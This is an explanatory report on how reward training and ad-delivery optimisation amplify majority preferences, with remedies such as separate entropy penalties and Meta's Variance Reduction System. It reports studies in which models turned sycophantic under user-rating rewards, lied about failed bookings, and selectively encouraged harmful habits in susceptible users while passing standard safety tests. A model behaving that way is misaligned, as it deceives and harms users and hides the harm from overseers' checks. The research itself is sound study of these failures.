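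Most of OPT-1.3B's mismatch with the reward model at β = 1 was likely already present in the reference model before training, because OPT-1.3B's reported distance from the reference model rounds to zero. Differences in length could account for much of the mismatch, so the measurements give little information about whether a minority's opinion disappeared.

The three rows for Llama-2-7B do not test how amplification varies with β, because Xiao and colleagues divide the reward model's scores by β before using them as the standard of comparison. At β = 0.1, this turns a 55% preference into an 88% preference. The distance falls as β gets smaller, which seems to contradict the claim that stronger optimisation distorts preferences more, but part of this apparent improvement may come from the change in the standard.

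### Models compared with survey populations

Opinion surveys measure a population's split directly, but usually not the split among the people who rated the model's answers. According to Xiao and colleagues, a 2023 comparison by Santurkar and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. An exponent of 10 or more would produce such figures from modest majorities, but so would several other processes, and one cannot distinguish them by measuring finished models.

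The same models are hard to survey before alignment. Liu and colleagues gave their survey questions to the three base models, which had learned only to continue text. All three chose whichever option came first on about 95% of the questions or more, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. Read literally, their answers would suggest extreme opinions before any human feedback. A survey comparison before and after alignment can therefore make a change in test-taking look like a change in opinion, in either direction.

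*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a more recent and much larger study from Meta, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading models. People's preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses. This is good evidence that current models offer a narrower range of responses than their users want, but it does not show which stage of training is responsible.

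*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports a problem that arises before anyone trains a reward model. Developers usually ask raters to choose between answers that a model has written, and the study found these answers too alike for a reward model to learn how people differ, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. If 30% of raters want an answer that puts tradition first but every candidate puts self-expression first, the data will contain no votes for tradition. The minority's preference is then missing before optimisation starts, and a larger β would not bring it back. The researchers collected 233,319 comparisons using more varied candidates and published them as the Community Alignment dataset.

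### Loss of variety and loss of a minority's view

A model's wording can become repetitive without the model losing a minority's view. For example, it might express two opposing opinions, each in one stock phrase. A vocabulary test would rate it as less varied than a model that expresses a single opinion in a hundred different ways, even though only the second model has lost the minority's view.

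Slocum and colleagues give an example of lost variety. They asked a model trained with DPO for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. In both stories they print, the doctor is called Amelia and is caring for an ailing father. Presumably no group of raters set out to promote that name. But names signal gender and ethnicity, so if nearly every fictional doctor has the same name, most groups will rarely appear as doctors, whatever the raters thought about them.

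Slocum and colleagues attribute both kinds of loss to the KL penalty. They argue that the optimal policy will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when a person has no strong preference between them. This follows from their formula only if raters slightly prefer one word or the reference model already favoured it.

### Other causes of narrow output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before reward training and could narrow a model's answers by itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiments it mostly did not, since confidence after SFT was low when the examples were evenly mixed. But the researchers deliberately trained the model on conflicting answers to the same question. If a developer collects only one polished answer per prompt, the data don't show that people disagree, and SFT alone could produce a model that confidently gives a single view.

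Raters may also prefer text that feels familiar. The power law would then amplify a reading habit that most people share rather than the opinion of a larger group. Liu and colleagues' DPO data rule out familiarity as an explanation, because the same two survey answers alternated as the preferred one. In ordinary chatbot comparisons, familiarity is hard to separate from opinion.

The wording of the question also matters. Liu and colleagues' prompts tell the model that it can choose only one option. Repeating the same answer would be consistent behaviour in a person, and a model that does this may simply be giving what it treats as the best answer. Asking the model to estimate how the public would divide is a different task, which Liu and colleagues avoided because a model's stated percentages may not match the probabilities it uses when it answers.

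Models can also pick up preferences from one another. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models leaned the same way as the models that had produced their training data, even when they were trained only on mathematics problems. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, so some of the similarity among the 21 models in Meta's study could come from copying, without new raters or further reward optimisation.

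## Training on users' own engagement and approval

Developers can also train a language model on what its users click, like or rate highly, without hiring raters. The reward then comes from the same kinds of reaction that are used to allocate an advertising budget. Some users react far more often than others, and the model may have information about the person it is answering, so the group with the most influence may not be the majority.

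### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training AdLlama, a language model for this tool, on past clicks. They collected ads for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and targeting. They kept texts with at least 2,000 impressions, which gave them about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these preferences and trained the 7-billion-parameter language model to score well on it, using a KL penalty and a length penalty to limit the optimisation.

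Recording only the winner of each pair discards the size of the gap. Suppose viewers click on one text 3.3% of the time and on another 3.1%. With 2,000 impressions each, the text with the higher click rate would win only about 64% of such pairs because of chance. With 20,000 impressions each, it would win about 87%. Measured against the click rates, these shares correspond to amplification exponents of about 9 and 31, before any reward optimisation. The effect is the same as keeping only the majority verdict of a panel of thousands of raters.

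The reward model captures these differences imprecisely, because it scores a text only from its wording. Meta's reward model predicted the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not been trained on. If it assigned the higher-scoring text a 57% chance of winning in every pair, the two scores would differ by 0.28. With two possible texts and β = 0.1, full optimisation would still raise the higher-scoring text's share of outputs from 50% to 94%.

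From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations. After adjusting for each advertiser's past click rate and other traits, Jiang and colleagues estimate that AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Without the adjustment, click rates were 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a gain of 13%.

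Jiang and colleagues do not break this result down by viewer group. They adjust for the advertiser's industry, budget and experience, but not for the viewers' age, sex or race. The average click rate could therefore have risen even if it fell for some viewers. For example, if men made up 60% of the audience and their click rate rose from 3.1% to 3.6%, the overall rate would reach 3.3% even if women's fell from 3.1% to 2.85%.

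A related weakness of the training data is that Meta's delivery system chose who saw each text, so a text could beat the one it was paired with because it reached people who click readily. After training, the advertiser chooses up to five texts, and the delivery system shows the best performers more often. The same small preference can therefore affect both which texts the model writes and how often people see them.

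### Hearts for a chatbot

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

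| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often press the heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Training multiplied the odds of a "bye" by 2.8 in the second version and by 4.0 in the third. Since 2^1.5 is 2.8 and 2² is 4, the amplification exponents are about 1.5 and 2. Both are far below the 10 that the formula gives at β = 0.1, partly because the other two rewards also shaped the replies.

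The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Hearts were most common in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues split the results by type of conversation, not by group of users, so the results do not show whether people who press hearts changed the chatbot for people who never do. Some spillover is plausible, because the third version kept saying goodbye to a user who had typed only gibberish and given no sign of wanting to leave.

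### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

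A modest change in the mix of rewards can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. The flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall when the rewards are weighted 70% and 30%, but 0.10 higher when they are weighted equally. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, this change in weights raises the flattering answer's share from 35% to 73%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not say in its May account how much the thumbs data contributed.

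OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

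The May account describes a change in the model's general behaviour and does not compare groups of users. It mentions that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory matters for groups because a model can use it to infer what kind of user it is talking to.

### A susceptible 2%

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users who rate a chatbot's replies, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ratings. In each round they used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They built four settings:

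- In therapy talk, the user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and rates encouragement highly.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful and later rates the chatbot higher after doing it.
- In political questions, the user rates agreement highly.

When every user rated in these ways, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the habits, lie about bookings, play down risks and endorse extreme views.

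In therapy conversations, the researchers also mixed susceptible users with users who gave high ratings only to sound advice. Each message came with a short user profile, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still advising the others properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

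When a model can tell users apart, a minority can be harmed by getting the replies it rates highly, rather than by being overruled by the majority. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and sound advice 5, while the rest rate them 2 and 7. A model that had to treat everyone alike would give sound advice, because its average rating would be 6.96, compared with 2.14 for encouragement. A model that can tell the users apart would get a higher average, 7.04, by encouraging the susceptible users and advising the rest. The overall gain is only 0.08 points, but it is four points in conversations with susceptible users, and training can adjust those replies separately. Giving these users' ratings more weight would not help, because the model already gives them the replies they prefer.

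The outcome depends on how well the model can recognise susceptible users. With the ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 5/9, or 56%. A weak clue is enough if half of all users are susceptible, but if only 2% are, the clue must be about 61 times as common among susceptible users as among others.

Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, varying the clues that distinguished them. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target susceptible users even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When both groups started with identical messages and profiles, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations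 with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. Its four versions used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, or vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, vetoes stopped the model from making false claims about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

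All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble. The 2% result therefore shows that this kind of targeting can emerge from ordinary-looking feedback, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in real products. It also comes only from the therapy-talk setting.

### When past choices decide the next data

Each round of training in that experiment used conversations with the latest model. When a system learns from data it helped to produce, the effects of its own past choices can look like independent evidence. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that sends police to where they have recorded the most crime.

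Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball, visit the district it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If crime is equally common in both districts, the split of visits settles at a random level. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, as with Thompson sampling when every viewer likes both ads. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the visits.

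The split can take a very long time to become lopsided. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, it would typically reach 60 to 40 after about 14,000 balls, and 90 to 10 only after more than three trillion. It shifts faster if the gap is larger or balls are removed sooner. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, two districts had expected crime counts of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. A proportional split would have given the first district 56.7% of the visits, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

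The error comes from counting crimes without allowing for the number of visits. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard records in proportion to how often the police go to each district. If 90% of visits go to the first district, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the second. Crimes then enter the urn at rates proportional to

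0.9 × 0.1 × λ₁ and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the true crime rates. The number of visits cancels out, and the split settles at λ₁ to λ₂. For rates of 10% and 11%, that is 47.6% to 52.4%. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn approached the proportional split. The correction assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

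An ad optimiser that divides likes by views corrects for how often each ad was shown. A bandit algorithm can still lock in early, but that happens because one ad has had too few views. A developer who gathers every answer that users approved makes the same mistake as in the urn model, because the total isn't corrected for how often the model gives each answer, and frequent answers tend to collect more approvals.

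### Repeated training of language models

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the urn to language models. It shows that when models learn by imitation from unlimited data, each new model reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on. If the developer keeps only approved answers, and users approve answer A 22% of the time and answer B 20%, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of A by 1.1. The amplification exponent therefore equals the number of rounds. If A and B start out equally common, A's share is 52.4% after one round, 72% after ten and 99% after fifty.

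Data from outside the loop can stop this growth. The paper's main message is that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic data are abundant. In the example, if a tenth of every training set came from a fixed source with equal numbers of A and B, the share of A would level off at about 68%.

The result of repeated training with a KL penalty depends on the reference model. The exponent stays at 1/β if every round starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, but grows by 1/β each round if training starts from the latest model and uses that as the reference. In the second case, with β = 0.1, a 51% majority would get its answer 60% of the time after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

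Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar contrast in experiments. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained them with DPO to prefer the previous round's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the optimism grew in most configurations, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, traits did not grow, except in one case that combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, where growth stopped after the second round.

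Roe and colleagues also tested plain imitation, in which no answer is preferred over another. Traits mostly held steady or faded, as expected when nothing favours them. In the tests with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. These experiments had no groups of raters, and in the DPO tests the newer answer always won. They therefore show how a consistent preference builds up, but not how the preference of a 51% majority does.

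New judgements collected between rounds of training can correct a reward model's mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which a large reward model stood in for human raters and judged new answers each time. The trained models exploited errors in their own reward models less and less, although the improvement slowed after three rounds and some exploitation remained. Combining the judgements from every round worked best. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. The study simulated a single rater with consistent preferences, so its results do not show how repeated rounds affect a minority of raters.

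### Users who leave and users who change

Feedback comes only from people who are still using the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when badly served users leave. In each round, the number of users in a group is

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

and the developer retrains the system on whoever remains. If the fraction who stay is constant, the group's size settles at the number of new users divided by the fraction who leave. With 1,000 arrivals per round, a group that loses 5% of its users each round settles at 20,000 people, and one that loses 6% at about 16,700. Retraining then favours the larger group, which can widen the gap.

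One of the paper's examples shows how an equal split between two groups can break down. One group wants a setting of +1, the other wants −1, and the system picks the average of its users' wishes. A user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and their chance of staying is e^−loss. Equal numbers of new users from each group arrive every round. If the groups are the same size, the setting is 0 and everyone is equally dissatisfied. If one group is slightly larger, the setting moves towards it, so a larger share of its members stay. These assumptions imply that each round multiplies a small imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10, so a 51–49 split among users would become roughly 57–43 after twenty rounds.

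Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with similar accuracy for two equal groups. Chance fluctuations gave one group a small lead, and after 500 rounds the training data contained almost nobody from the other. Giving more weight to badly served users prevented this.

For a test with people, they built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each participant copied out tweets in one dialect and said whether they would keep using the system. In a simulation based on these answers, the weighted method raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 70% to 85%. However, the researchers assigned the dialects to participants, who might not have acted as they said they would.

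Losing users in this way and targeting susceptible ones can look equally good in a company's data, because losing users removes dissatisfied people from the sample and targeting keeps people who approve of harmful answers. Meta's chatbot team found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, which helped justify using hearts as a reward. But this is a correlation among people who chose to press a button, so it cannot show whether training on hearts makes other users stay.

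Users' tastes may also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which a model's outputs influence what people prefer, and those preferences decide which outputs go into the next round of training. Most earlier work on such loops treated preferences as fixed. If people come to like what a model already gives them, a 51% preference could grow into a real 80% majority. A model that gave the favoured answer 80% of the time would then match its users' tastes, and a survey taken then would show no amplification.

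## Ways to limit the amplification and what they cost

Platforms and developers can limit amplification at several points, and most remedies for advertising have a rough counterpart in reward training. Some remedies work only if the platform or developer knows, or can guess, which group each person belongs to.

| What the remedy changes | Advertising | Reward training | Group labels for people |
|---|---|---|---|
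| How evenly the system divides shares | A minimum or merit-based share for each ad | A larger bonus for varied answers | Not needed |
| The score of a favoured option | Adjusted bids | A penalty on answers with a particular trait | Needed for bids; the penalty needs labels for answers instead |
| Whether groups share one pool | A separate budget for each group | A separate reward model for each group | Needed, or inferred from the data |
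| The measure of success | Reach instead of clicks | The worst-off group's reward instead of the average | Not needed for reach; usually needed for the worst-off group |

### A guaranteed share for each ad

The simplest guarantee reserves a fraction m of the views for every ad and lets a bandit algorithm divide the rest. With two ads, the rule is

share of ad a = m + (1 − 2m) × b_a

where b_a is the share the bandit algorithm would choose by itself. If m is 20% and the algorithm would give the worse ad 3%, that ad gets 21.8%. Epsilon-greedy already works this way.

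If two ads have like rates of 23.1% and 20.7%, showing the worse one loses an average of 2.4 likes per hundred views. Compared with always showing the better ad, the fraction of likes lost is therefore the worse ad's share of views times 2.4/23.1, or about 1% for every ten percentage points of share. The merit formula of Wang and colleagues offers another kind of guarantee: if the merit function is the like rate raised to the power k, the designer has fixed the amplification exponent at k, so it cannot rise as the campaign grows.

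| Rule | Worse ad's share | Likes per 1,000 views | Likes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the better ad | 0% | 231.0 | 0% |
| Minimum share of 10% | 10% | 228.6 | 1.0% |
| Minimum share of 20% | 20% | 226.2 | 2.1% |
| Merit rule, k = 5 | 36.6% | 222.2 | 3.8% |
| Merit rule, k = 1 (proportional) | 47.3% | 219.7 | 4.9% |
| Even split | 50% | 219.0 | 5.2% |

These figures assume that the better ad is already known. In a short campaign it is not, so guaranteeing each ad a minimum share loses fewer likes than the table suggests. UCB1 would still give the worse ad about 29% of the first 15,000 views, so a rule that applies only when an ad's share falls below 20% would rarely change the split. A minimum share also helps when the better ad happens to get few likes at the start and the algorithm favours the worse one. With 20% of 15,000 views, the better ad would get 3,000 views, enough to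 measure its like rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, which would often correct the mistake.

Guaranteeing each ad a minimum share of impressions loses few clicks when the ads have similar click rates, and more as the gap widens. In Samsung's test on JD.com, the best and worst ads had click rates of 3.94% and 2.0%. Compared with showing only the best ad, splitting impressions evenly between these two would lose 25% of the clicks, and a 20% minimum would lose about 10%.

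Which feature the guarantee protects also matters. In Sehgal and Svirsky's test of Meta's optimiser, an even split among four photographs earned 24% fewer likes than the optimised campaigns, but much of that loss came from spending on the less effective crop of each scene. A photographer who cares about complexion could reserve half the budget for each complexion and let the optimiser choose the crop within each half. This needs no information about viewers, because the photographer knows who is in the pictures, but it doesn't control which viewers see them.

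### Meta's Variance Reduction System

After audits found skewed ad delivery, a US lawsuit forced Meta to correct who sees certain ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government's June 2022 complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms for housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Under the settlement, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under that law. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and stopped using a tool for housing ads that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

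Imana and colleagues explain how the VRS works. For each housing ad, Meta takes the users who match the advertiser's targeting and calculates what share of all their ad impressions over the past 30 days went to each group. This is the eligible ratio, the target for the ad. Once the ad is running, Meta compares the target with the delivery ratio, each group's share of this ad's own impressions:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

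The sum is over the groups. If the target is 50% men and 50% women and the ad's impressions split 40/60, the variance is 10%, because 10% of impressions would have to move from women to men to meet the target. This differs from variance in statistics. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

To reduce the variance, the VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid for a user by a number that raises or lowers the chance of winning the auction. The model that chooses whether to raise or lower that chance uses a numerical summary of the user and a deliberately blurred measurement of the current variance. It does not receive the user's race or gender.

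Small bid adjustments can be enough to close a large gap in delivery. The job ad in the earlier example was worth 2.2 cents in auctions for men and 2.0 cents in auctions for women, and it won 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. Lowering the bid for men by 4.5% and raising the bid for women by 5% would make both worth 2.1 cents, and the ad would win half of each. Such small changes would work because rival bids are closely spaced, which is also why a small difference in predictions led to a large difference in auctions won.

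The settlement does not require every ad to come close to its target. It sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay below a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives the results for January to April 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Achieved |
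|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so it could not check the underlying counts in the same way.

Imana and colleagues identify several weaknesses in these terms. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a gender variance of zero if the target is 50/50. Ads of every size also count equally, so Meta could comply while exempting the largest ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Their evidence does not show that Meta exempts large ads, but the targets would not reveal it if it did.

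### The effect on reach and cost

Imana and colleagues measured the system from outside by running identical ads with and without it. They switched it on by declaring an ad to be about housing, although the ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to an audience from North Carolina voter records with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Six ads, three audiences, and separate tests for race and gender gave 36 pairs.

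Race variance exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS, but with the VRS on it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS, so the system had little to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's target, so they estimated it as the average delivery of the ads that had the VRS on. This somewhat overstates how well the system works, because similar results always lie close to their own average. Still, a golf ad and a hair-product ad would be unlikely to reach such similar audiences unless something was adjusting the delivery of both towards the same target.

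Ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw it. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down" because it narrows a disparity by reducing one group's exposure without increasing the other's. The VRS may not explain all of the extra cost, since the two versions ran on separate audiences with different competition, and declaring an ad as a housing ad could change more about how the platform treats it than whether the VRS applies.

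Meta also voluntarily applies the system to job and credit ads, though apparently less strongly. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black when the researchers declared no category, 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it a housing ad.

Meta's legal obligation was temporary. Under its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the term would extend to four years if the parties agreed on numerical targets. They agreed in January 2023, and the department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no earlier end as of November 2025. Unless the court has extended the term, Meta has been free since late June to weaken the system or drop it. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta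 still had special categories for employment, housing and financial ads in September. Those categories also restrict targeting, so Meta could keep them without adjusting bids.

### Splitting the budget by group

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They divided $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with one $20 campaign under the VRS. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Balanced delivery therefore does not require the extra cost of the VRS. These comparisons did not include ordinary delivery, however, so balanced delivery may still cost more than ordinary delivery.

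Splitting a budget equally between two groups also does not reach equal numbers of people if one group costs more to reach. If reaching a thousand people costs $8 for men and $10 for women, spending $50 on each group reaches 6,250 men and 5,000 women. Reaching equal numbers with the same $100 would take about $44 for men and $56 for women, and would lower the total from 11,250 people to 11,111. Spending all $100 on men would reach 12,500.

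Advertisers often cannot split a budget this way themselves. US rules on the platforms bar them from demographic targeting in housing, job and credit ads, and few advertisers know their audience's race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget using the estimates it already makes for the VRS.

Corpus and Koenecke also point out that a platform does not know everyone's group. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and lets advertisers target only the first two. A campaign split between men and women would therefore exclude users labelled unknown. These include some non-binary people and people who leave few traces online, and the latter tend to be poorer. A government agency that advertised public services this way could replace one unequal audience with another.

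In January and February 2025, Corpus and Koenecke ran a budget split for the state agency's ads to entrepreneurs that kept unknown users in the audience. The split, which they describe as a middle ground, reduced the skew compared with no gender targeting and cost less than targeting only the labelled groups. The VRS has a similar gap, because Meta leaves impressions to users of unknown gender out of the gender calculation. Guidehouse found too few such omissions to change whether Meta met its targets.

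### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

In reward training, developers can flatten the final shares by changing the penalty. The KL divergence from the reference model has two parts:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π ln π − Σ π ln π_ref

Σ π ln π is the negative of the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. −Σ π ln π_ref is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model considers improbable. Standard RLHF multiplies both by β, so weakening the pull of the reference model also weakens the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight in a method they call Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

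average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

For two answers, the best policy then satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer A. The amplification exponent is now 1/α, whatever the value of β. At α = 1, the raters' odds pass through unchanged. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the formula gives the majority's answer these shares:

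| α | Exponent | 55% majority | 60% majority | 80% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | 10 | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 73% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 62% | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |

The reference model still has some influence at α = 1. In the earlier example, where it gives answer A 90% of the time but 60% of raters prefer B, the policy now gives B 55% of the time. This is close to the share of raters who prefer B, whereas standard RLHF with the same exponent gives B only 14% of the time.

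Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the penalty altogether. They look for a penalty that depends only on the policy's own probabilities and makes the best policy match the reward model's preferences. They prove that it must be the entropy term with α = 1, apart from terms that do not matter here. The best policy is then

π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′)

For two answers, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry share. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence would not remove the bias.

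The method is difficult to apply because a language model chooses among all possible texts, not just two good ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If each nonsense string scored 20 points below a good answer, it would be about two billionths as probable, but together they would take nearly all the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments, the average distance from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Neither final distance is close to zero, so the trained models were still far from the theoretical result.

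The same difficulty helps explain why Slocum and colleagues lost quality near α = 1. They suspect that noise in raters' judgements also contributed. Their formula raises the reference model's odds to the power β/α. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a text that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about eight times less likely before the reward is applied. This setting restores proportion among opinions, but it also removes most of the protection against badly written text.

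They trained Mistral-7B models with α from 0.1 to 1.1, and intermediate values gave the best results. Raising the randomness of each token, the usual way to add variety, soon produced mostly nonsense, but their models did not, even at α = 1.1. On hard school mathematics problems, their method needed 84 attempts to match what standard DPO achieved in 128, but standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems. One version that performed fairly well at every level of difficulty had α = 0.12. That lowers the exponent only from 10 to 8.3, and the model would still give the answer favoured by a 55% majority 84% of the time, so better results in mathematics don't show that minority opinions have been restored.

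### A penalty on one trait

Developers concerned about a single trait can correct it without changing the rest of the policy. Shapira and colleagues consider all policies that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the model did before reward training. They derive the one closest to the standard RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence. Developers can train this policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a user's false belief.

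For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from the earlier formula for a trait's odds, which reward training multiplies by M₁/M₀. Subtracting c from the scores of agreeing answers multiplies those odds by e^(−c/β). The two effects cancel when

c = β ln(M₁/M₀)

and no penalty is necessary if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the earlier example, a few very high scores raised a trait from 50% of answers to 99% at β = 0.1. A penalty of 0.47 would hold it at 50%. At β = 1, where the trait became rarer anyway, the penalty would be zero. In this example, the policy's average learned reward falls from 0.99 to 0.65, though this is a real loss only to the extent that the reward model was right to score those answers so highly.

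Like the VRS, the method shifts a score just far enough to bring one measured frequency back to a baseline. It doesn't need user labels, but it needs a reliable way to tell which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Without that, the penalty would also apply when a model agrees with someone who is right. The baseline can also be poor. If a model already endorsed a mistake 30% of the time, the method would not reduce that rate.

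### Rewards for separate groups

A single reward model cannot represent groups that want opposite things, a point that Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) make in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their alternative is to score answers separately for each group and train the policy to raise the lowest average score. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises

min over groups g of Σ π(y) r_g(y)

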